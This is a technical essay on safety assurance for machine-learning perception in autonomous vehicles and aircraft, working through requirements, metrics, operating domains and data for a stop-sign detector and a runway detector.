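# Safety assurance for autonomous perception systems: meeting requirements, run-time monitoring and certification tools

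## What perception systems do, how they fail and what assurance must show

A perception system is the part of an autonomous machine that turns raw sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, including which objects are present, where they are and what the signs require. Self-driving cars, drones and service robots have one, as do aircraft that use a camera to find the runway. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues on a 2024 seminar of safety engineers and machine-learning researchers, describes the common pattern as sense, understand, decide, act. Perception covers sensing and understanding, and the decision software can respond only to what perception passes on.

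The understanding step usually runs on a neural network, a program trained on example images rather than written as a set of rules. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that no other method can find pedestrians in ordinary camera images of a city street.

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that such a machine is safe enough to use. For road vehicles, "safe enough" usually means the absence of unreasonable risk, the phrase that ISO, the international standards body, uses in its specification on AI in cars. This allows errors, provided the vehicle as a whole copes with them. Carmakers do not always achieve this. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police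 hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. The example is convenient because the sign is simple and the consequence of missing it is obvious.

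The camera delivers a stream of still frames. Pre-processing evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes each frame to suit the network. It can also reject a frame that is too dark, too noisy or spotted with dead pixels, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. This stage is a small safety mechanism because it lets developers assume a minimum quality of input in later stages.

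Next comes the detector. For every object that it finds in the frame, it outputs four numbers, (x1, x2, y1, y2), which fix the corners of a box around the object. The classifier takes the contents of each box and attaches a label from a fixed list, in this case the types of traffic sign that the car will meet where it is meant to drive. (Many networks do both jobs in one pass; the division is conceptual.)

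A single frame matters little because the camera usually captures the same object many times. At 50 km/h, a camera running at 30 frames a second takes one roughly every half metre, so the same sign can appear in about 170 frames over the last 80 metres before a junction. The tracker combines these with information from other sensors and keeps a running estimate of where each object is and how it moves. Hawkins calls this component an object database and notes that its capacity is finite, so it has to merge and discard entries. It can therefore lose a sign that the network found. The planner reads the database and chooses an action, and the brakes, steering and motor carry it out.

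Safety therefore depends on how the system performs over each encounter with a sign, however many frames that encounter spans. One bad frame among 170 does no harm, but a long run of them does. Such runs are more likely than they would be if frames failed independently, because neighbouring frames share the same glare or the same branch in front of the sign.

### Four errors and their hazards

If the detector misses the sign for most of the encounter, the planner does not trigger braking and the car crosses the junction at speed, into the path of any traffic coming from the side.

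If the network falsely detects a stop sign, mistaking a tree or an advertising board for one, the car brakes where drivers behind don't expect it. The likely accident is a rear-end collision. Hawkins adds that drivers who cannot predict the car's behaviour may pull out suddenly to overtake it.

In a classification error, the box is in the right place but the label is wrong. If the classifier confuses one speed limit with another, the car may accelerate where it should slow down. If it labels a stop sign as something else, it has produced both a miss and a false detection.

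Position errors are the easiest to overlook, because the network has found a real sign and named it correctly. If the system places a sign meant only for vehicles leaving the motorway over the through lane, the car brakes hard in fast traffic. A runway detector can make all of these errors too, but position errors matter most there, because an aircraft that lines up some metres to one side of the runway is in trouble even though the detector has found the runway.

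Developers cannot minimise every type of error at once. A detector that reports signs on weaker evidence misses fewer real signs but also reports more that are not there. In Hawkins's stop-sign case, the developers train many candidate networks and choose among those with the best available trade-off between these errors, so they must decide how bad a missed sign is compared with a needless stop.

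The same error can also be harmless at one moment and fatal at another. Ferreira and colleagues cite work on an obstacle detector whose errors threatened the car only at certain combinations of speed and distance to other vehicles. For this reason, the seminar participants quoted in Troubitsyna and colleagues called a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component a contradiction in terms. Engineers can measure a network's performance on images, but safety is a property of the vehicle, so they need an argument that connects the two.

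### Broken parts, software faults and functional insufficiencies

Harm can start with a broken part, such as dead pixels, a corroded connector or a failed processor. Engineers have long dealt with such failures by estimating how often each part fails and adding spares.

A software fault is a mistake in the design or code, and it recurs whenever the same circumstances arise. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly give the example of a Patriot missile battery in the first Gulf War. A number conversion in its software lost precision over time, so the battery failed to track an incoming Scud missile, and 28 soldiers died.

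A functional insufficiency is a limit in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken and the code runs as written. It leads to an error only when some circumstance in the world, called a triggering condition, exposes it. For example, a sign detector trained on few images of signs with the sun low behind them may work well for months, then fail when the car drives west on a clear evening. Replacing the camera would not help, and a code review would find no bug.

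The survey by Ferreira and colleagues sorts the inputs that upset perception networks, and most of its categories can serve as a list of triggering conditions:

- Weather and light change the image while its content stays the same.
- An object belongs to no category that the network has. Their example is a dog crossing the road in front of a network whose training set of street scenes had no label for dogs.
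- A familiar object takes an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the training pictures came from summer.
- Someone tampers with the scene, for instance by painting black lines on the road that the network takes for a lane.

Two of the survey's other entries fit the scheme less neatly. The first is sensor defects, which are in the same category as weather because a dead pixel and a raindrop both alter the network's input. The remedies differ, though, so a safety engineer has to keep the two apart. The second is errors on ordinary images. The survey puts the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, at close to 91% correct on test pictures assumed to resemble the training pictures. For many of the remaining errors, nobody could name a triggering circumstance. This seems to me the weak point of describing failures by triggering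 conditions, which works much better for fog than for an ordinary sign in ordinary conditions.

### Operating conditions, monitors and the safety case

Nobody can show that a detector works everywhere, so developers first define its operational design domain (ODD), the places, weather, light and speeds in which it has to work. For the stop-sign detector, the ODD includes levels of rain and fog, the angle of glare, and how far dirt or branches may cover a sign. Hawkins adds a description of the data itself, such as image size and resolution, because a different camera can invalidate test results even on the same road in the same weather. The experts in Troubitsyna and colleagues' study called the poor specification and inconsistency of ODDs across industry a critical issue. If two engineers would define the same system's ODD differently, the claim that it is "safe within its ODD" means little.

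A run-time monitor watches the system in operation and raises an alarm when something is wrong, which starts a fallback such as slowing down or handing over control. Older monitors mostly assume that perception is correct. For example, a monitor on a factory robot can compare the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle and stop the robot if the margin is too small. Ferreira and colleagues observe that a car that stopped for every object its laser detected would hardly move, so a monitor for learned perception has to assess whether the network's output is reliable.

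The safety case holds all this together. It is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Its smallest form has three boxes, filled in here with a result from the stop-sign example:

| Box | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within the fog levels of its ODD, the detector finds stop signs well enough for the car to stop in time. |
| Argument | Performance on images with artificial haze is a fair guide to performance in real fog, and the required score is high enough for safe stopping. |
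| Evidence | In tests, the chosen network keeps the required score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. |

The score is mean average precision, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when a detector finds the right objects in the right places without reporting objects that aren't there. The claim could be false even if the evidence is correct. Software-generated haze may differ from fog on a wet lens, or the score may hide poor detection of the distant signs that matter most for braking. Safety engineers call such specific doubts defeaters, and both of these question the argument from the test result to the claim rather than the result itself.

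### The 4+1 principles and where a network strains them

Long before road vehicles used learned perception, Hawkins and colleagues compared software safety standards from several industries and found that they shared a few underlying principles. These are called the "4+1" principles because four concern the software and a fifth applies across them. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines the gaps that arise when a system relies on AI and traces them to sources of uncertainty in the assurance argument. Going through the principles one at a time shows where that uncertainty enters the argument.

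Developers must define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards. If an infusion pump can read one keystroke as several and deliver 100 mL an hour instead of 10, an engineer can write the requirement to prevent this in one line. But nobody can write down what a stop sign looks like from every angle in every light. Training a neural network on examples avoids that problem, but leaves no full specification to check the network against.

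Engineers must preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into detail. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its software released the spoilers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft, only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side and its wheel slid on the water, so neither condition held. Two of the 70 people on board died, even though the software had met its specification. The gap between intent and detail is wider for a perception network, because engineers must translate "stop at stop signs" into a property of pixels and training images. Troubitsyna and colleagues list that translation as an open challenge.

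The software must also satisfy the requirements, and someone has to verify that it does. Hawkins and colleagues cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose engines probably shut down too early because inadequate testing missed a software error. Testers can follow the branches of ordinary code, but an image has so many possible values that no test campaign can cover the operational design domain. Mathematical proof would require formal models of neural networks, which the seminar participants thought were unlikely to become feasible. They were more hopeful about proofs for monitors and planning software. The stop-sign example includes some formal evidence about the network, but this evidence covers only limited changes to given images and does not establish that the network is correct on the road.

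Besides meeting every requirement, developers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that no requirement mentions. In 2005, a Boeing 777 flew out of Perth with an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The software had stopped using it, but a restart erased the record of the fault, and when the back-up also failed, the software went back to using the broken one. In principle, an analyst could have found this flaw by asking what each design decision might lead to. A neural network has few such decisions to examine because its behaviour depends on a large number of learned parameters, and it can also give a wrong answer with high confidence.

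The "+1" requires confidence in proportion to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one, and because the two fail independently, the computerised system needs less evidence than it would alone. Independence is harder to claim for two networks trained on similar images, since the same fog may cause both to fail. It is also unclear how much confidence a test score justifies, and Troubitsyna and colleagues found no consolidated view on the metrics.

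Even so, the principles remain relevant. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues say in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still apply but need supplementing, especially where machine learning is used for perception. Burton and colleagues also build on conventional assurance, and claim only that their extensions, in combination, "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

### Who does the work, and in what order

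The developer analyses the hazards, builds the system and writes the safety case. An independent assessor, with no stake in the release date, checks the safety case for anything the developer overlooked. Some independence is also needed earlier, within the project. In the stop-sign example, people outside the development team create the verification images, because developers who know the test tend to fit the network to it, even unintentionally. The authority decides whether and where the machine may operate, and can later revise that decision. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several had entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

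The developer starts with the vehicle and its hazards, derives requirements for the detector and then for the data, and only then collects images and trains candidate networks. Engineers test the chosen network and, where possible, verify it by proof, both before and after installing it in the vehicle. Alongside this work, they design the redundant sensors, monitors and fallbacks that must cover the remaining insufficiencies. The safety case also starts early, with Hawkins drafting its first fragment as soon as the requirements exist and adding to it at every stage. Assessment and approval come before service, and monitoring continues for as long as the machine operates. Test results can also change earlier decisions. If a test in fog exposes a weakness, the developer reports it to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who may add a sensor, lower the speed or take dense fog out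 of the ODD.

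## Turning a hazard into requirements on the detector, its operating conditions and its data

Engineers need numerical requirements for the network and requirements for the images, each traceable to the hazard, because they cannot test a detector against the instruction "be safe". In his stop-sign use case for BSI, the British standards body, Hawkins labels the safety requirements on the detector SR, their translation into requirements for the network MLR, and the data requirements DR.

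| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Starting point | No more than a set number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct place, in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres |
| SR2 | Do not detect stop signs that aren't there (with a limit of 99% per frame) |
| SR3 | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| MLR1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 on stop signs |
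| MLR2 | Keep that score over a list of weather, light and sign conditions |
| DR1 | Use images like those from the car's own camera |
| DR2 | Use only signs found on UK roads |
| DR3 | Draw each box around the whole sign, including any hidden part |
| DR4 | Use equal numbers of every sign |
| DR5 | Include every viable combination of the listed conditions |

### How many missed signs are too many

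The hazard is a car that crosses a junction without stopping. Carmakers grade such hazards with ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. Analysts rate how badly the accident could injure people, how often the situation arises and how easily those involved could still avoid harm. The three ratings combine into a grade from A to D, or the label QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough.

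Hawkins cites this standard as the way to arrive at a permitted number of missed signs. But a grade sets how rigorously engineers must develop a part, not how often a network may be wrong. The number fits better under ISO 21448, the companion standard on functional insufficiencies, which requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each hazard. The QM label can also lead engineers to stop the analysis too early. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses a driver-assistance system to argue that perception components with this label can still cause harm through functional insufficiencies.

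The analysis should also cover tampering. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) combines the hazard analysis with the threat analysis that carmakers carry out for cybersecurity, and bases both on the same description of the system. Engineers could then compare the goals that result from a sticker on a stop sign with those that result from a patch of mud on it.

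Hawkins doesn't specify how many misses are permitted. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the developer allows one missed stop sign per 10,000 miles and that the car meets two stop signs a mile. The car would then meet 20,000 stop signs in 10,000 miles and could miss only one, so the later requirements would have to limit misses to 5 in 100,000 encounters. This isn't an especially strict allowance. If one in a hundred missed signs led to a collision, there would be one such collision every million miles.

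The allowance applies to the car's perception as a whole, so the network may not have to meet it alone. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a widely used method for building safety cases, says that redundancy from components without machine learning can reduce the burden on the network. Suppose a map supplies 99% of stop signs, and the signs it lacks are unrelated to those the camera misses. The network could then miss 5 in 1,000 signs. If the map lacks exactly the new or temporary signs that the network also finds hard to detect, it does not reduce the burden on the network.

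### From encounters to frames

SR1 combines a distance with a rate. Hawkins bases the distance on the room a car needs to stop comfortably, given its top speed and its worst braking performance, but he doesn't print the calculation. A rough version is easy to reconstruct. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, needs a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

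Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, assume a delay of 0.3 seconds and treat braking of up to 2 m/s² as comfortable. With these values, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 52 metres to stop. Detecting an obstacle at 80 metres leaves a margin of 28 metres, which the car covers in about 60 frames at 30 frames a second. At about 62 km/h, the car needs the full 80 metres to stop.

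The rate causes more trouble because SR1 counts frames, while the hazard concerns encounters. Two detectors can both succeed in 95% of frames but differ greatly in how many signs they miss. The first fails in about nine of the roughly 170 frames in each encounter, scattered along the approach. The tracker bridges these gaps, so the car never misses a sign. The second detects 95% of signs in every frame of their encounters and the other 5% in none. If signs appear in similar numbers of frames, this detector also satisfies SR1. Yet it misses 5,000 signs in 100,000, or one every ten miles, which is 1,000 times the allowance of 5 in 100,000.

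The second detector is extreme but plausible. A network that has never learned to recognise a badly faded sign will probably fail on it from 80 metres up to the junction. At the opposite extreme, a detector whose failures are independent from frame to frame has a 0.05⁴ chance of missing four given frames in a row, about 6 in a million, which is already well inside the allowance. Both detectors can satisfy SR1, so a developer who has measured only the share of good frames does not know how many signs the car will miss.

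SR1 also gives every frame the same weight, although at 50 km/h those taken in the last 52 metres before the sign come too late for a comfortable stop. A car queuing for five seconds, 20 metres from the sign, adds 150 easy frames to the average and makes the detector look better than it is.

A requirement that closes this gap has to be stated in terms of encounters. It could say, for example, that in all but 5 of 100,000 encounters, the detector shall report the sign in the correct place in enough frames for the tracker to confirm it before the car is 52 metres away. Hawkins says that the system architect can specify how many good frames the car needs per sign, but SR1 does not include that number. Testing such a requirement takes tens of thousands of encounters. The car can't count failed encounters in service, because it has no way to identify the signs it has missed. *Coordinating Stakeholders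 in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about pedestrians and suggests substitutes such as the network's estimated uncertainty, the weather and the time of day.

The same weakness occurs in other worked examples. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, limits missed pedestrians to 7% within 50 metres and position errors to 50 centimetres. Its developers adapted these requirements from an earlier paper. Limits adapted this way may suit a demonstration, but they have no link to a tolerable accident rate on a particular road.

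*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes a more demanding form of requirement. Analysts list the facts the car must perceive, then set a detection range, a time limit and a bound on uncertainty for each driving situation, based on the crash risk that a wrong decision would cause there. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) supports setting separate bounds. In its model, a perception failure with a probability of one in 1,000 reduces safety more on open road than at intersections when the car is fast, and more at intersections when the car is slow. A single 95% requirement for all driving would be too lax in some of these situations or needlessly strict in others.

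### False signs and misplaced signs

SR2 is ambiguous. Where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". If the 99% applies to "shall not detect", the network must report no stop sign in more than 99% of such frames. The 99% could also apply to "detect", in which case the network breaks the rule only when its probability of reporting a false sign exceeds 99%, and a detector that reports a false sign in half of these frames passes. Hawkins presumably means the first, but two teams could still build and test to different readings, so the requirement should make clear which one it means.

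Even the stricter reading doesn't specify how false detections may be distributed over time. At 30 frames a second, 1% of an hour's driving is 1,080 frames. If they are scattered, the tracker can discard them all. If they are consecutive because the network misclassifies one advertising board as a stop sign, the detector reports a false sign for 36 seconds. False detections therefore need a limit on events per mile or per hour, just as misses need a limit per encounter.

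SR3 sets an error limit of 1.2 metres but does not specify a direction or a permitted rate of exceptions. An error of that size along the road hardly changes where the car stops, but sideways it may lead the system to assign the sign to the wrong lane. Separate limits for the two directions would match the hazards more closely.

### What mean average precision measures

The network outputs boxes in an image, so someone has to translate requirements stated in metres and encounters into a score for those boxes. Hawkins uses mean average precision as the score. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) still describes this kind of translation as a major open issue.

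The calculation starts with intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover together. If the true box is 40 by 40 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 1,200 square pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A tester chooses a threshold, often 0.5, and counts a detection as correct if its IoU is at least that high.

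Precision is then the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Every report has a confidence score, and accepting less confident reports raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision averages this area over object classes, and sometimes also over several IoU thresholds. MLR1 concerns only stop signs, so there is only one class. Hawkins doesn't state the IoU threshold, and 0.90 has no fixed meaning without it.

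Detectors with the same average precision can make very different errors. A detector scores 0.90 if it finds 90% of the signs in the test images, never finds the rest and makes no false reports. A detector that finds every sign also scores 0.90 if one in ten of its reports is wrong at every level of confidence. The first detector meets MLR1 but fails SR1, the safety requirement from which Hawkins derived MLR1, because SR1 requires detection in 95% of frames.

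The score also depends on which images are in the test set. At two signs a mile, a car has a stop sign within 80 metres for only about a tenth of its journey. A test set of only pictures with signs would not measure false detections during the other nine tenths.

A detection can also pass the IoU test but put the sign in the wrong position. Suppose the car judges distance by the sign's size in the image, and the network draws a box inside the true one that is 10% too narrow and 10% too short. The IoU is 0.81, well above the usual threshold. But the sign would appear to be 89 metres away when it is really at 80, an error of nearly 9 metres where SR3 permits 1.2. If the sign is 20 pixels wide, staying within 1.2 metres at that distance would require measuring its width to within about a third of a pixel, so the car would need other sensors or a map to locate the sign.

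Hawkins recognises that the threshold needs justification and proposes calculating distances from video images to show that any box that fails the overlap test also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. As printed, this check would show only that the overlap test is no stricter than necessary. To protect the car, the developer has to show the converse, that every box that breaks the distance limit also fails the overlap test, but the shrunken box above is a counterexample.

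### Weighting errors by their consequences

Average precision gives all objects equal weight. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) similarly notes that a detector that always reports a non-existent object directly in front of the car gets roughly the same score as one that always reports it 30 metres behind.

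Several researchers have therefore built scores that weight errors by how much they matter to driving. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) replaces ordinary recall and precision with versions that weight each object by its criticality. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains that criticality depends on how close the object is, whether its path and the car's collide, and how soon. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only visible objects that significantly affect the car's motion planning. It also compares the corners of bounding boxes, because a planner has to keep clear of an obstacle's edges and its centre matters less.

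Box overlap can also be too strict. In *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021), one large box around two road users fails the 0.5 overlap test for each, even though a car that avoids the box avoids both. *EPSM* (2025) adds lane detection to the score because a lane error changes which objects are critical. The misplaced motorway sign in the stop-sign example shows why this makes sense.

Kaul and colleagues go furthest in giving errors a physical unit. For a missed object they calculate the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. For a false one they multiply the average braking it would provoke by the time it persists, which gives a loss of speed. Their formula was written for other vehicles, but for a stationary object at distance R it reduces to

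a = v² / (2(R − v·t)),

and that works equally well for a stop line. It turns the distance at which the car first notices the sign into a braking demand. These are the results for 50 km/h and a delay of 0.3 seconds, with Kaul and colleagues' severity bands:

| Distance when the car first notices the sign | Braking needed | Severity band |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 1.3 m/s² | Safe |
| 40 m | 2.7 m/s² | Moderate |
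| 25 m | 4.6 m/s² | Critical |
| 20 m | 6.1 m/s² | Imminent |

Below about 14 metres, the car would need to brake at more than 10 m/s², the assumed physical limit. A developer could use this table to write separate allowances for late detections and complete misses, which a score of 0.90 doesn't distinguish.

On two public driving datasets, Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of the errors of three perception systems fell below the thresholds they used for critical errors. Their measure also changed the ranking of two systems on the nuScenes dataset. CenterPoint produced more false cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its false cars lasted for less time and would have caused about a third less unnecessary braking. AB3DMOT did better on the other dataset, Argoverse 2.

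These results are better for finding suspicious errors than for setting a pass mark. The test for a possible collision does not account for lanes or road boundaries, and about 90% of the supposedly critical missed cars on nuScenes were off the ego vehicle's path, half of them more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues say the scores are suitable for screening and searching for failures, not for safety certification.

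A model based on distance and collision course gives a roadside stop sign little or no criticality, because a car that drives past the sign doesn't hit it, but missing the sign can kill. A planner-based score handles this correctly if the planner obeys signs, because removing the sign changes the plan. However, the score also inherits the planner's faults, and *Risk Ranked Recall* objects that such simulations can confuse safety with the goal of making progress. SR1 is simpler because it covers only signs on the planned path. For signs, that yes-or-no relevance test, combined with the braking table, is probably more useful than a general criticality score.

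### Writing down the operating conditions

MLR2 requires the same 0.90 over six features: rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, how much of the sign is covered, and damage to the sign. Rain and fog are each rated none, low, medium or high. Hawkins calls the list simplified, and it would need more precision before anyone could test against it, such as a visibility in metres instead of "medium" fog.

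Specifying conditions in physical units also shows how they are linked. If visibility is 40 metres, no camera can detect a sign 80 metres away, and the car can stop comfortably within the visible distance only if it is travelling at about 43 km/h or less. The developer therefore has to exclude such fog from the ODD or make the permitted speed depend on visibility, a choice that is not apparent from the grades in the list.

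Hawkins structures the ODD according to ISO 34503. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain that this standard separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions the system may meet. Nobody can specify those conditions completely. The designer brings the ODD as close to them as possible and has to make sure the system switches off outside the ODD. The ODD description covers fixed scenery, moving elements and parameters such as weather. Each parameter needs a type and a range that people can understand and, where it applies, a distribution.

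Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, identified relevant conditions using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways in which light, the medium, the object, the camera or the algorithm can disrupt computer vision. They judged 954 entries relevant to changes in a single image. Comparing other sets of conditions with such a list can reveal omissions. Hawkins's six features, for example, include neither motion blur nor the camera's angle to the sign.

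Conditions can also apply to only one direction. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work by Ye and Wang, who derived the necessary detection range and angle from the geometry of freeway entrances and the motion of vehicles. A car's sensors may perform well in general but fail to detect vehicles in the sector where merging traffic appears.

Cappi and colleagues carry out the most complete published refinement of this kind, for a camera that finds the runway during landing. They begin with the aircraft and define a landing cone by six ranges:

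| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

The system must permit a landing whenever the aircraft is inside this cone. Because an object detector cannot determine which of two parallel runways the pilot wants, the second version of the ODD requires the aircraft to be inside the cone of only one runway. That runway must also have the usual threshold stripes and be fully visible. The third version, at image level, is the set of all pictures that a camera could take during such landings. This set is infinite, so nobody can check all of it.

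To make the cone usable, the engineers project it into the image with two matrices. One converts the positions of the runway's corners into the camera's coordinates, and the other converts those coordinates into pixels. This turns the ranges for distance and attitude into ranges for the runway's position, size and shape in the image. The engineers express weather in terms of the image's contrast and brightness.

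Domain experts also specify which features the network should rely on. A runway's shape and main markings are essential to recognising it. A control tower may support the decision, but the network must be able to recognise the runway without one, and the colour of the surrounding grass should make no difference. Cars and a central divider are evidence against a runway because they suggest a motorway. For a stop sign, the octagonal shape and the lettering would be essential, while the trees behind it should make no difference.

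A fourth version restricts landings to clear daylight, because the image generator, Google Earth Studio, could produce neither bad weather nor realistic night scenes. Such a restriction, which comes from a limit of the tool, is legitimate if someone reports it to the engineers responsible for the aircraft, as the process requires, and if the aircraft is operated within it. Cappi and colleagues later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which removed the reason for the restriction.

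Exact ranges also make contradictions easier to find. The aiming point lies 300 metres beyond the start of the runway, and the cone extends to within 0.08 nautical miles, or 148 metres, of that point. At that distance the aircraft has passed the first 150 metres of the runway, so a forward-facing camera can't have the whole runway in view. The near end of the cone, as defined in print, therefore conflicts with the visibility condition. The developer has to end the camera's task earlier or accept partly visible runways.

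### Human eyesight as the standard

Hawkins requires the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. He does not say how well such a driver does, so nothing links this standard to the score of 0.90. Hu and colleagues show how to measure human performance.

Their rule is that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either. To compare frost, blur and noise on one scale, they define visual change as one minus a standard measure of how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered image. Zero means no visible loss and one means that nothing recognisable remains. They showed images for 200 milliseconds each to about 2,000 people, who decided whether there was a car in them. Five people judged each image. They set the limit of the tolerated range at the point where human accuracy dropped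 significantly, for example 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for colour changes.

Within that range, Hu and colleagues require 95% confidence that the network's accuracy is no lower than on the original images. ResNet50, an image classifier, did not meet this requirement for noise. Its estimated loss of accuracy was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61, so the upper limit for the loss was about 1.5 points. The test therefore could not rule out a loss, but it did not prove that noise harmed the network.

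The requirement limits how much performance can drop when images are altered, but it sets no minimum performance. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, a network passes even though it is correct on only about a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones. A stop-sign detector would therefore need both this requirement and a limit on missed signs in clear weather.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the comparison to 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of image damage and 16 categories of object. They plot accuracy against visual change for people and for a network. Their index is

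1 − (area by which the human curve exceeds the network's) / (area under the human curve),

so a network that is nowhere worse than people scores 1. None of the networks they tested fully matched human performance over the whole range, although a few were slightly better at particular levels of damage. They selected strong models of the time, and newer ones may do better.

The thresholds hold only for a given task and type of image. The limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when Hu and colleagues moved from ordinary photographs to a set of very small ones, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with stop signs. A limit based on 200-millisecond glimpses may also be too lenient, because a driver at 50 km/h has nearly six seconds to look at a sign over the last 80 metres. The scale suits changes such as noise, blur and brightness, but it is doubtful whether it can represent a branch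 in front of the sign.

Railway researchers have a measure that avoids some of these difficulties, the distance at which people notice objects on the track. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) collects these distances, which range from 147 to 600 metres for an adult-sized target and from 106 to 320 metres for a child-sized one. Unlike accuracy on photographs, a distance can go directly into a braking calculation. However, the ranges are so wide that a system matching the shortest distances would be much worse than the best human performance.

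The comparison with human performance sets how much fog or noise the detector has to withstand, and relevance weighting identifies the errors that deserve attention. The permitted number of misses still has to come from a decision about acceptable risk, because neither method provides it.

### Requirements on the images

The data requirements are meant to give the network a reasonable chance of meeting the requirements above. Hawkins's developers collected about 52,000 camera images with 43 classes of traffic sign on German roads, for a car that will drive in the UK. To satisfy DR1, they argue that the camera performs comparably to the car's and has the same resolution. For DR2, they remove signs that UK roads don't have. Neither check covers the position of the signs, which usually stand on the other side of the road in Germany because Germans drive on the right.

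DR3 affects the scores as well as the labels. If a branch hides half of a sign, the correct box still surrounds the whole sign, so a network that draws a box exactly around the visible half gets an IoU of only 0.5. Hawkins has the labelling staff trained for such cases and checks random samples of their work.

DR4 requires equal numbers of every sign, so the developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and leave out some of the many speed limit signs. This balance helps a network learn rare signs, but signs are not equally common on the road, so Hawkins doesn't want the verification images balanced.

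DR5 is the hardest to meet. The features in the list have 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 possible values, so there are

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations. With 52,000 images spread evenly over 43 classes, each class has about 1,200, and fewer than 1,000 remain after the developers set aside a fifth for internal testing. Even if no two images showed the same conditions, hundreds of combinations would have no stop sign. One image for every combination and class would take 74,304.

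DR5 covers only viable combinations of conditions, which reduces the number that need images, because low sun and dense fog, for example, rarely occur together. But even if half of the combinations were impossible, the developers would have only about one image for each of the rest, too few to learn or measure anything about a single combination. Hawkins includes a table for the distribution of images over the conditions but leaves its cells empty. He reports too few images with heavy rain, and fills the gaps using mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. DR1 applies to these additions too, because artificial rain raises the same doubt as artificial haze. Cappi and colleagues leave that question about their synthetic runway images to future work.

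A more realistic requirement would be to cover every pair of conditions. The six features produce only 183 pairs of values, and 1,200 well-chosen images could show each pair several times. Some dangerous cases combine three conditions, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign, and Hawkins adds these cases to the verification set on the advice of experts. A developer could meet a requirement to cover all pairs plus a list of known hard combinations, and an assessor could check it.

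The number of images can also overstate how varied the data is. If each physical sign appeared in 30 neighbouring frames, 1,200 images would show only 40 different stop signs. Cappi and colleagues describe the same risk for runways, where thousands of similar pictures of one runway can lead a network to memorise it, while a few dozen per runway may miss unusual cases. A data requirement should therefore state a minimum number of separate signs or runways as well as the number of images.

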